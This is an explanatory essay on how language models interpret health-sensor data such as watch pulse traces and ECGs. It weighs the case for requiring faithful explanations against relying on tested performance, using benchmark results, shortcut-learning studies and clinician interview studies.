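# Clinical trust, accountability and the limits of explanation when language models read health-sensor data

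## How language models read health-sensor data and why they are opaque

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to continue text. People now use them to interpret body measurements such as heart traces, pulse readings and sleep records from watches, rings, patches and hospital monitors. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* reports that such systems moved rapidly from prototypes to consumer products with links to personal data between late 2025 and early 2026. A large model has billions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell from them why it gave a particular answer. Such a model is called opaque, or a black box. Clinicians, regulators and computer scientists disagree about how to respond to this opacity. Some hold that nobody should rely on a prediction without an explanation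 of it. Others would accept thorough testing instead, and others want models whose computation a person can follow.

A hypothetical 62-year-old's watch flags an irregular pulse. A language model with access to the watch's data writes that atrial fibrillation is possible and that poor sleep probably triggered it. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting, which makes the pulse irregular and raises the risk of stroke. The wearer or their doctor has to decide how to interpret the message.

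### From the wrist to the sentence

The watch measures the heart indirectly, by shining a light into the skin and recording how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood through the wrist, and that blood absorbs more of the light. The resulting wave is a photoplethysmogram, or PPG. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes, so it can show what the upper chambers are doing. A PPG shows only when each pulse reached the wrist and how strong it was.

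A turn of the wrist or a loose strap can produce bumps in the raw wave that look like heartbeats, so software typically checks the wave against the watch's motion sensor, throws out the worst stretches and marks the peaks in what remains. The gaps between peaks give the heart rate, and the variation in those gaps gives heart rate variability. Gaps that vary without any pattern trigger the irregular-pulse flag. The watch has no sensor for sleep, so it estimates "minutes asleep" from stillness and heart rate.

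People choose the rules for preparing sensor data, and those choices are not visible afterwards. For one experiment in *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model*, Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues (2024) prepared 15 days of wearable data per person. They removed any value more than four standard deviations from the population median and filled the remaining gaps with the median of the training group. These steps are ordinary, but an extreme value may be a sensor fault or may be what a doctor would want to know about, and filling gaps with the median makes a missing night look like a typical one.

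The same name can also refer to different measurements. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *AskWearables*, found that "sleep minutes" meant time in bed in one widely used set of test questions but time asleep in their own software. They also built records in which a phone and a watch had both logged some of the same walking. Given both rows, an OpenAI model added them and reported 11,405 steps for a day on which the person took 7,409.

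A language model usually receives the 62-year-old's week as a flag and some daily figures, and often a different model raised the flag. In *Multimodal PPG-Based Arrhythmia Detection Using a CLIP-Initialized Multi-Task U-Net and LLM-Assisted Reporting*, one neural network checks the pulse signal for rhythm disorders, and Gemini, a general-purpose model from Google, then writes the report. Gemini receives pictures of the waveform, clinical details and the detector's output, but it was not used to train the detector and has no access to the computation behind that output. Its report is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method or step accounts for a model's prediction after that model has been built.

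### Text, pictures and encoders

The simplest way to give a language model a signal is to write it as text. *Health-LLM* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this early on with sentence templates. A typical prompt gave a person's 14-day averages (812 steps, a resting heart rate of 66.54 beats per minute and 487 minutes of sleep) and asked for a score from 0 to 10 for readiness to exercise. The preprint also included a task on detecting atrial fibrillation from the intervals between heartbeats. The conference version has ten tasks on mental health, activity, metabolism and sleep, and no cardiac ones.

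When sensor data is given to a model as text, a person can read exactly what the model received, but the text can be too long for the model to take in. Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SensorLM* that one day of minute-by-minute recordings from several sensors takes over 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That was more than most models of the time could handle.

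A picture is more compact, and for ECGs it is often what a clinic has. In *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024; journal version March 2026) note that places with few resources may have only a printout or digital image of an ECG, not the raw signal. They trained a model named PULSE on more than a million ECG-image examples, and it beat general-purpose models by 15% to 30% in average accuracy. Pictures suit daily watch data less well. In *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 51.2% to 36.6% when it was given the same wearable records as charts instead of rows of text.

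The remaining route is an encoder, a separate network that turns the signal into lists of numbers that other parts of the system can use. Google's SensorLM uses one. Its input for one day is a grid of 26 measurements for each of 1,440 minutes. Twelve measurements concern heart rate and its variability and come from the PPG; the others come from motion, skin temperature, skin conductance and air pressure. The encoder cuts the grid into patches and compresses them. One training objective makes the numbers for a given day more similar to those for a text describing that day, and less similar to those for texts about other days. Another trains the system to write the description.

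A chest X-ray in a hospital archive normally comes with a radiologist's report, but nobody writes reports on ordinary days of watch data. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated SensorLM's captions automatically from averages, trends, logged activities, sleep periods and moods, covering 59.7 million hours of recordings from more than 103,000 people. As a result, the model's language for describing the body comes largely from templates rather than from clinicians who looked at the signal. And because the model receives PPG data as minute-level figures, it can pick up an irregular rhythm only to the extent that those figures reflect it.

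*A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Personal Health Large Language Model (PH-LLM), a version of Gemini with extra training on sleep and fitness. PH-LLM is a useful comparison because it uses both text and an encoder. For coaching, it receives daily figures as text. Experts rated its sleep advice at 4.61 out of 5 on average, against 4.75 for advice by human specialists, and its fitness advice was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. It also scored 79% on sleep-medicine exam questions, compared with 76% for a sample of human experts, though the exam tests knowledge of sleep medicine and not the ability to interpret a person's data.

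Cosentino and colleagues added a small adapter to PH-LLM to predict how people would rate their own sleep. The adapter converted the mean and variance of 20 measurements into two artificial tokens, which they placed in front of the text. PH-LLM matched conventional statistical models only with those tokens. It did worse with text alone, the version a person could read in full.

### How well current models read wearable data

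WearableQA, which researchers at Meta and KAIST released in September 2026, tests language models on real people's records. It has 4,084 questions about 200 users, whose records include blood tests and up to 500 days of daily measurements. Each question has ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. Of the 14 models tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 72.9%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 60.2%. The other twelve scored below 54%. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on questions of medical interpretation than on questions that required working something out from the measurements. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 63.5% on the first kind and 45.0% on the second.

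In a benchmark comparison directly relevant to the 62-year-old, Lee and colleagues asked models how strongly two signals moved together in a particular user. Some pairs go together by definition, such as steps and calories burned in activity. For others, such as resting heart rate and stress, the answer can be found only in that user's data. The links in both groups were equally strong, but GPT-5.4 got 63.2% of the definitional pairs right and 15.0% of the others. A model with scores like these could easily write that poor sleep goes with heart trouble, because that is common knowledge, without having found the link in the wearer's own data. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.2% and 94.2% on the same two groups, so not every model has this weakness.

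These models are already a generation old. In November 2026 Kodathala and colleagues gave newer ones a full 45-day export as text, as the baseline for their own data-access product. On 100 simple questions about simulated people, such as average sleep over seven nights, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98%, GPT-6.2 Astra 96% and Gemini 4 Neon 82%. All 18 of Gemini's failures were runs that hit a cap on output length, so its score is little evidence of how well it does arithmetic. On 120 questions from an older set, PHIA, the same models scored 67%, 65% and 43%. Part of the shortfall comes from mismatches between the questions and the answer key. Thirteen questions ask about "heart rate" where the key uses resting heart rate, and seven ask about light sleep where the key counts all sleep. But real users also phrase questions loosely, and a confident answer to a slightly different question is a risk.

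Raw signals are harder for language models to interpret than daily totals. *HEARTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 110 tasks, with data ranging from glucose readings to brain waves, and let the models write code to analyse the files. On tasks such as classifying sleep stages, the best language model scored 0.48 and a naive baseline scored 0.33. Published specialised models averaged 0.85 on the subset of tasks for which a comparison existed. That gap is large, though the subset makes it approximate and the test predates the models of late 2026. Scores on general intelligence tests did not predict which language models would do well. For spotting an arrhythmia in a pulse trace, a specialised detector with a language model to write up the result is probably still the better design, although the wearer then depends on two opaque systems.

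### Where the opacity comes from

Some of this opacity is a business decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the parameters of their strongest models, and watch makers keep the formulas for their "readiness" and "recovery" scores secret. Companies could end this kind of opacity by publishing, but that alone would not help a cardiologist much. Anyone can download the 70 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3.3, and hardly any of those numbers means anything alone.

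Language models are hard to explain because of their size. Each answer results from billions of small multiplications, and no short list of them explains it. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, argue that this complexity makes the usual tools for explaining machine-learning models fail on language models. They add that the same input can produce a different output on a second run. Kodathala and colleagues measured how often this happens with wearable data. They put 20 sleep questions to six openly available models five times each, with the full record in the prompt, and the five answers agreed exactly in only 49% of cases. Even a perfect explanation of one answer might therefore not apply to the model's next answer to the same question.

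A doctor knows what a resting heart rate of 110 means, but the features a network learns for itself are numbers with no name or unit. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder called SensorFM on more than a trillion minutes of recordings from five million people, by hiding parts of the data and having the network reconstruct them. SensorFM's learned features predicted 34 of 35 health outcomes and personal traits better than features that engineers had designed by hand. They also outperformed facts such as age and sex on 24 of 30 tasks. On this evidence, models limited to named quantities would have less information to work with.

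Part of a model's analysis becomes easier to inspect when the model writes code. When Lee and colleagues let GPT-5.4 write and run Python on the wearable records, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 71.3%. A programmer can check such a script line by line to see, for example, how it averaged two weeks of sleep data, but the script does not show why the model chose to look at sleep or why it inferred a diagnosis from a low average.

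The last source of opacity is the signal itself. When a network reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray, a radiologist can look for the cloudy patch on the same film and overrule the network, even if its inner workings are a mystery. Doctors can do something similar with an ECG because they learn to read one. But few clinicians have ever studied a raw PPG pulse wave from a wrist, let alone a day of it, and medicine has no long tradition of reports on such waves to learn from. Even summaries of wearable data take some practice to read. The six sleep specialists who wrote cases for PH-LLM had up to 46 years of professional experience, and all had training in reading wearable data and translating it into the terms of sleep medicine. So the doctor of the 62-year-old faces an opaque model and an input that is nearly as hard to read. Doctors ordinarily check a colleague's judgment by looking again at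 the original evidence, but this doctor mostly can't do that and has to get different evidence instead.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and grounding

An explanation of a prediction can succeed or fail in separate ways, and much of the disagreement about explanations comes from running them together.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. For example, a model might write that it mentioned atrial fibrillation because the gaps between pulses were irregular. If the mention disappears when the age in the prompt is changed from 62 to 25 and the gaps stay the same, age also influenced the output, and the explanation was not fully faithful because it omitted this.

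Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. "Poor sleep probably set it off" is highly plausible because most people have felt their heart race after a bad night, and the sentence sounds like a sensible doctor. Language models write fluently, so they can easily produce plausible explanations. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a critical review, warns that a model's rationale can read well and still be unfaithful to the computation behind the answer.

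Grounding is the degree to which the findings in an explanation are present in the recorded data. Kodathala and colleagues found a failure of grounding when they asked a small OpenAI model to draft a message to the user's manager. The draft said the user had slept "about 5 hours", but the model had received no sleep figure. The same problem is more dangerous when models interpret ECGs, and according to *ECG-R1* (2026), existing models often produce analyses that are plausible but clinically wrong.

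A grounded explanation can be unfaithful. The 62-year-old may really have slept badly all week, but the model may have mentioned sleep only because such messages usually do. A grounded claim can also be false. The claim that atrial fibrillation is possible can at least be tested, because an ECG during an irregular spell can confirm or rule out the disorder as its cause. A normal ECG the next day is weaker evidence, since atrial fibrillation can come and go. For the claim about sleep, the watch can show that the nights were short, if its estimate of "minutes asleep" is right. But nobody can repeat the week with longer nights to find out whether the pulse would have stayed regular.

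## The case for requiring an explanation before relying on a prediction

A doctor who receives the message about the 62-year-old's pulse could ask for the reasons behind it and refuse to act until they are given. Some ethicists think doctors should treat every opaque model this way. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) gave one of the fullest statements of this view in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They count a system as explainable if a person can reconstruct why it produced its predictions, and they conclude that leaving explainability out of clinical software "poses a threat to core ethical values in medicine".

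They have two kinds of explanation in mind. One covers how the system reaches its conclusions in general, much as a doctor knows the chemistry behind a blood test. The other covers a single prediction, and blood tests have no equivalent. They accept good performance alone only where nobody can provide an explanation. That exception may be larger than they intended. If nobody can yet explain faithfully why a language model wrote a given sentence, their rule would accept the model based on its test results, even though they also call explainability an ethical prerequisite for software that supports critical decisions.

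The view is still common. *Beyond the algorithm*, an April 2026 article on AI ethics in radiology and oncology, reports that the literature treats explainability as an ethical and practical necessity. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, from June 2026, defends a milder version, in which the right explanation depends on what the system can offer and what the clinician needs. Clinicians using a tool that reads images should at least know its tested performance, its known failures and whose data it was trained on. If the tool writes text, they should know what it may have left out or reworded.

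Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They sorted the arguments into nine themes and concluded that explainability should not be required, provided that a clinician makes the final decision. They think the arguments do count against black boxes that act on their own.

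The case for the requirement rests mainly on four arguments. Some support requiring a faithful explanation, while others support requiring only a relevant one, meaning information that bears on whether the prediction is right or what to do about it, even if the model didn't use that information.

### Catching an error in one patient

Suppose nine out of ten irregular-pulse flags from a watch turn out to be atrial fibrillation. The doctor then knows how often to expect a false alarm, but not whether a particular flag is one. Doctors often have information about a patient that the model doesn't. If they can see what a prediction is based on, they can check it against that information and reject the prediction if it's based on something irrelevant. Amann and colleagues think this helps most when a recommendation is far from what the clinician expected.

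Suppose the explanation attributes the flag to irregular gaps between three and four on Saturday afternoon. The 62-year-old remembers digging in the garden at that hour with a loose strap, so the doctor has good reason to doubt the flag. That reason holds only if the explanation is faithful. If the detector responded instead to several quiet stretches at night, the doctor would be dismissing a sound warning because the explanation cited Saturday afternoon.

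A relevant explanation is enough if the doctor only wants to know where to look next. If the message lists irregular stretches at night and the recording contains them, the doctor can ask the wearer to use an ECG monitor overnight. That is a sensible next step even if those stretches did not contribute to the flag.

Amann and colleagues concede that explanations mostly help with systematic errors, such as those that occur when a patient differs from the people in the training data. Random errors are much harder to spot, and if the doctor happens to agree with the model, probably nobody will notice them. Few doctors can read a PPG wave, so they may know which hour of data led to a prediction and still be unable to judge that data.

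Blackman and Veerapen raise a more general objection when they discuss treatment recommendations. They argue that an explanation adds nothing, because a clinician who has other information about the patient can weigh a black box's output against it, and a clinician who has none can't assess the explanation either. This seems to overlook that most clinicians are somewhere in between. In the garden example, the doctor could have learned about the digging at any time, but had no reason to connect it to the flag before knowing which hour mattered.

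*Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (May 2026) argues that explanations matter more in low- and middle-income countries, because clinicians there often can't order a confirmatory test or ask a specialist. The need is real, but for the same reason those clinicians have fewer ways to check an explanation, so a persuasive wrong one would probably do the most harm there.

### Exposing a shortcut

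In training, a model learns whatever goes along with the right answer, which is sometimes a by-product of the illness, its treatment or the recording device rather than the physiology doctors care about. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, from August 2026, gives an example close to the 62-year-old's case. If most of the atrial fibrillation ECGs in the training data share a similar heart rate, the model may learn the rate instead of the rhythm. A watch detector with the same fault might mistake the fast pulse of a fever for atrial fibrillation, and miss atrial fibrillation at a slower pulse.

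Such a model can still score well, because test data from the same source usually contain the same by-product. Its accuracy on those data doesn't show whether it has learned physiology or a shortcut, but an explanation of what it uses could. That explanation matters even more when a model finds something in an ECG that doctors don't normally look for there, such as a weakly pumping heart. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a September 2026 review, notes that physicians may hesitate to act on such predictions if they can't tell whether the model relies on meaningful features or on artifacts.

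The best-known medical example involves X-rays. According to Amann and colleagues, a model at Mount Sinai hospital used them to separate high-risk from lower-risk patients very well, but did far worse at other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its high-risk intensive-care patients.

*PhysioTRACE* (2026) documents a similar problem in two ECG models, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small. In the data, the odds of the label the models had to predict were about 11 to 12 times as high on one kind of recording device as on the other. The researchers tested whether they could identify the device from the numbers inside each model, comparing only recordings with the same label. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.959 with ECGFounder and 0.897 with CLEF-Small. The CLEF-Small score was 0.147 higher than the score from predicting the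 device using the label, age and sex.

A model can carry information about the device without relying on it, so the researchers also varied how strongly device and label were correlated and measured how well the models predicted in each case. CLEF-Small met all of the study's main criteria for harm from a shortcut. The effect remained when they used only recordings from the 1990s, and it was much smaller but still present when they used only ECGs that people had checked. When they tried to remove the shortcut by deleting the direction in CLEF-Small's numbers that best indicated the device, they also lost useful medical information, and a new test still recovered the device with a score of 0.830. They can't be sure that the device itself is the cue, because it is also associated with the period, the clinic's workflow and the mix of patients.

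*Mixed Signals* (2026) studied shortcuts under more controlled conditions, with known causes. It used networks that detect heart attacks from ECGs but had come to depend on one of three recording artifacts, one of them from a muscle filter. The artifact alone could flip 75% to 91% of the heart-attack calls. The researchers then asked language models to find the fault without hints. Two of them, Opus and GLM, identified all three artifacts, which recordings carried them and where in the network the shortcut was. None of the language models reported a fault in a control case that had none. After they edited the networks to switch the shortcut off, detection scores on new ECGs rose from 0.67–0.69 to 0.83–0.86, with one exception at 0.79.

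This is good evidence that knowing what a model relies on can lead to a repair. But the explanation must be faithful, because one that pointed to plausible heartbeats while the network relied on a filter would hide the fault. The explanation in *Mixed Signals* also described a whole network and was useful to people who could change it. The 62-year-old's doctor has no access to the detector's parameters and couldn't repair it anyway. The argument is therefore a strong reason for developers to investigate their models before release, but a much weaker one for attaching an explanation to every message.

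Developers can also find some shortcuts without explaining any predictions. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a January 2026 review, describes comparing a model's performance across subgroups and checking whether a third variable correlates with both the input and the label. These checks only work if somebody thinks of the right variable and records it. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a June 2026 study of an imaging technique, warns that even data from a single device can contain shortcuts. If researchers enrol patients in one period and healthy volunteers in another, a model can learn to treat the effects of a software update or a worn sensor as a sign of disease. Watches get software updates too, and a developer could easily forget to compare results by version.

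### Consenting and objecting

A patient's consent means little if the patient doesn't understand the treatment and its risks. Amann and colleagues argue that when a model shapes the recommendation, patients need to know roughly how it works, and that doctors can't explain this if the model is opaque. They add that a model built to maximise survival may recommend a treatment that a patient who mainly wants less suffering would refuse, and the patient can't notice the mismatch without knowing what the model was built to maximise.

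If the doctor suspects atrial fibrillation, the 62-year-old may eventually have to decide whether to take a blood thinner, which lowers the risk of stroke but can cause serious bleeding. To decide, they need to know how likely they are to have the disorder, how often the watch is wrong for people like them, and what the drug can do. Those figures come from validation and drug trials, not from an explanation of the flag. Blackman and Veerapen point out that patients already consent to treatment after a diagnosis of unknown cause, and the next section covers the related comparison with drugs whose mechanism is unknown. The point about values is stronger, but a company can state what it built a model to optimise without explaining any single output.

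In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) bases a right to explanation on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their interests to decision-makers and adapt to the decision-makers' rules. Vredenburgh argues that when people can't realistically avoid an institution, its power over them is fair and legitimate only if they can influence its rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. They can't do any of this without knowing the rules and the reasons for them. Because providing that information places a tolerable burden on institutions, Vredenburgh concludes that they owe it.

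*The Right to Explanation* uses the case of Kyle Behm, an American job applicant, to argue that people need more than evidence that something went wrong. Behm learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not have known what to do with that result.

The explanation has to be true and intelligible, but it concerns the rule the system follows, not how it produced a particular output. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian programme that sent debt notices for overpaid welfare. It assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Anyone who knew the rule could see the mistake without tracing the calculation behind a particular notice.

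Vredenburgh writes about institutions people can't avoid, whereas buying a watch is optional. But if a hospital used watch flags to decide who sees a cardiologist first, the 62-year-old could ask for the rule and the reasons for it, and object that it disadvantages people whose watches often lose contact with the skin. The explanation would have to describe the rule accurately, but it would not need to show why the detector raised a particular flag. To object that it came from an afternoon in the garden, the wearer would need a faithful account of which hours of data led to the flag.

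In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, an interview study from December 2025, one clinician asked, "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?" Patients wanted access to the raw data as well as clear summaries, even if they might not follow every detail.

Some philosophers deny that people have a right to an explanation in most cases. *No right to an explanation* rejects several versions of this right, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. The dispute matters somewhat less in a clinic because doctors, unlike welfare offices, have duties to inform their patients, so they may owe a patient reasons even if people have no general right to them.

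### Justifying an action

The fourth argument is that a doctor who acts on a prediction is responsible for the action and should be able to justify it. A doctor who can't say why the software produced the prediction seems to have no justification beyond having followed the software. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, from April 2025, adds that it seems unfair to hold professionals accountable for harm from decisions based on black-box output. Amann and colleagues worry that doctors will follow such output dogmatically to avoid blame, a form of "defensive medicine".

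The argument is weakest where it assumes that a doctor who can't explain a tool's output can't justify acting on it. The doctor can cite how well the tool performed in tests and how its output fits the rest of the case. Blackman and Veerapen compare black boxes with clinical practice guidelines, which doctors use all the time although about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor can usually find out what a guideline committee was thinking, but it shows that professionals often act on advice without direct evidence for it.

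How much justification the 62-year-old's doctor needs depends on the decision. An ECG is cheap and safe, so the flag and the patient's age are reason enough to order one. Starting a blood thinner on the flag alone would be hard to defend, and an explanation of the flag would not help much because the doctor would still lack an ECG. Relevant evidence is enough to justify either decision, even without an explanation.

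A doctor who ignores the flag is in a different position, because if the patient later has a stroke, the doctor will want to show what was wrong with the warning. Saying that it was based on an hour of gardening is a good answer only if that is true. A faithful explanation would therefore be most useful to a doctor who overrules the model. A later section covers whether a court would demand one.

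### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians are often less insistent on explanation than the ethicists. For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about devices that read brain signals and adjust their stimulation in response. The clinicians wanted clinically meaningful information more than details of how the algorithm works. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm, and only three brought up formal explanation methods unprompted. Eleven had concerns about the output, especially its safety and benefit to patients. Nine thought charts or simple statistics would help them understand the training data, and seven stressed the importance of clear safety limits.

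They still thought shortcuts could be harmful. One recalled a project in which a hormone level suddenly became important to an algorithm's prediction. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense" because the hormone level merely indicated a medication that only very sick patients received. The clinician caught this shortcut with a simple account of what the model used, although this happened during research and not at the bedside.

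For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians about ECG software. Most did not insist on understanding how an algorithm reached its decision as long as its accuracy was high. A few did want explanations, for instance to learn an algorithm's weaknesses or to reassure patients. This is weaker evidence against explanation than it looks, partly because the researchers defined explainability as fully comprehending every step from input to output. A busy doctor can turn that down and still want to know which part of the trace looks abnormal, and many of the clinicians liked pictures that highlighted it. Most also distrusted their current software, which one consultant called "wildly inaccurate", so the high accuracy they set as a condition was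 hypothetical.

Other clinicians want explanations mainly when they disagree with the model. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 HIV care staff a mock-up that predicted treatment failure from health records, not sensor data. One said they might open the explanation if the predicted risk differed from their own impression, but probably wouldn't bother if the two matched. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses about warnings that drew on vital signs. Senior clinicians tended to look at explanations when the output was unexpected or told them something new, while junior ones could also use them to learn.

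This habit saves time, but it lets some mistakes through. A doctor who expects atrial fibrillation and gets a flag for it won't ask why, and so won't discover that a loose strap caused the flag. As with the random errors that Amann and colleagues describe, the mistake goes unnoticed because the result matches what the doctor expected.

Rahman and colleagues also showed participants two explanation methods that named different factors, or ranked them differently, for the same correct warning. The participants didn't mind much, as long as the warning was right. That makes sense if they treated the factors as suggestions about what to examine in the patient, since such suggestions only need to be relevant. But someone trying to detect whether the model had used a shortcut would need to know which method accurately showed what the model relied on.

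Clinicians also like explanations that agree with them. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff about a skin patch that would warn of worsening heart failure. The patch didn't exist yet, so the example used laboratory values. Twelve ranked SHAP first out of three explanation methods. SHAP scores each input's share in the prediction, and the study displayed the scores as coloured bars. Ten participants said the result fitted their own clinical reasoning, and one cardiologist said it matched "what I would have guessed at first glance". They were judging plausibility, and a model that relies on a shortcut could produce an equally plausible chart.

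None of these five studies measured whether explanations improved anyone's decisions. Every warning in Rahman and colleagues' scenarios was correct, so participants never had to reject a wrong one. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would fix the transport first. But a score for how much a factor contributed to a model's prediction doesn't establish that the factor causes treatment to fail, so they could fix the wrong problem. A clinician in Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues' ECG study said that highlighting part of the trace "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". Haas and colleagues cite an experiment with radiologists in which explanations raised overall accuracy but also made participants less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong.

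## The case for relying on tested performance instead

Other philosophers and physicians think the 62-year-old's doctor should ask how often such flags are right in similar patients. If careful testing has answered this, they think the doctor can use the flag without knowing why the detector raised it. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View, which holds that a clinician may use a black box's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests required of drugs and devices.

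### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood. Theunissen and Browning, in *Putting explainable AI in context*, quote the philosopher Alex John London, who thinks doctors' knowledge of causes is often fragmentary in this way, so opaque software is not radically different from what they already use. He considers "careful empirical validation" the most important task and thinks patients suffer when people put explanations first.

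Breast surgery is a good example of that danger. For decades surgeons removed the whole breast and the muscles beneath it because they believed that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well, so the surgeons' explanation for removing more tissue was wrong.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) compares medical AI to a credence good, which people use because they trust whoever vouches for it. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and that other experts have scrutinised it. In *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study about diagnosing rare diseases, one interviewee would trust AI on the same terms as "a new cardiovascular drug" with a good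 randomised trial.

Software updates weaken the comparison with drugs. A tablet from the pharmacy contains the same molecule as the one in the trial, but a company can change a watch's detector overnight. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) note in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that the version in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends.

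Drug trials also test the drug on people with the disease, while developers often test software on stored data from people who may differ from its future users. This second difference is smaller than it sounds. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the drug analogy misguided, but they point out that drug trials often have unrepresentative participants too and soon go out of date. They prefer a comparison with X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because the operator has to know how the machine can fail.

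A drug acts on the body whether or not the doctor understands it, but a detector's flag helps a patient only if someone responds to it. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) therefore attribute reliability to the whole process of a person consulting a particular AI for a particular task in a particular way. A detector that performs well when tested alone may do little good in a clinic where doctors ignore half its flags.

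Most drugs that enter human trials fail, although nearly all had a plausible theory behind them. That is a reason to trust trials over theories. Cinà and colleagues draw a different but compatible lesson from these failures. Because trials are slow, expensive and usually disappointing, they argue, developers should use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins.

### Computational reliabilism

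In epistemology, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People are justified in believing what they see in good light, even if they don't know how the retina works. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply a version of this view, computational reliabilism, to medical AI. They imagine a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it gives trustworthy results most of the time, medical staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right, even though nobody can trace the calculation.

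Nobody can observe reliability directly, so Durán and Jongsma rely on four indicators, which Durán and a co-author first proposed for computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** they check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is a by-product of a poor simplification.
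- **Track record:** they consider how earlier attempts to design and run such systems have succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma consider the last one especially important in medicine, partly because a system can be reliable at one hospital and less so at another. They mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, which Abulibdeh and colleagues report agreed with clinical decisions only 33% of the time in Denmark, and 12% of the time for gastric cancer in China. No hospital should ignore disagreement on that scale, even though local doctors can be wrong too.

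Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't replace these indicators. If a second algorithm explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to accepting a post-hoc explanation without testing it. But a reliabilist could test the explaining algorithm too, for instance on networks with known faults, which is roughly what *Mixed Signals* did with language models. If the algorithm usually found the fault, reliabilism itself would justify trusting it.

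They present reliabilism as a view that doesn't require transparency, but later propose transparency as a further indicator and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out the black boxes they set out to defend.

A high test score is not enough either, as *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) shows. This newer version of the theory sorts the indicators into three types: technical performance, scientific practice, and the social process through which a community comes to see an algorithm as reliable. Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, some of people wanted for or convicted of crimes and the rest of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954, where 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained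 it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had picked up some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán holds that however well the network sorts photos, its output does not justify believing that someone is a criminal.

That seems right, but it makes the view more demanding, because someone has to know enough about criminality, or about the heart, to see when a good score is misleading. *Beyond transparency* acknowledges in a footnote that a supporter of post-hoc explanations could use them to show that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant.

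Even a justified belief in an algorithm's result doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a preterm baby. Among doctors who put safety first, some would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

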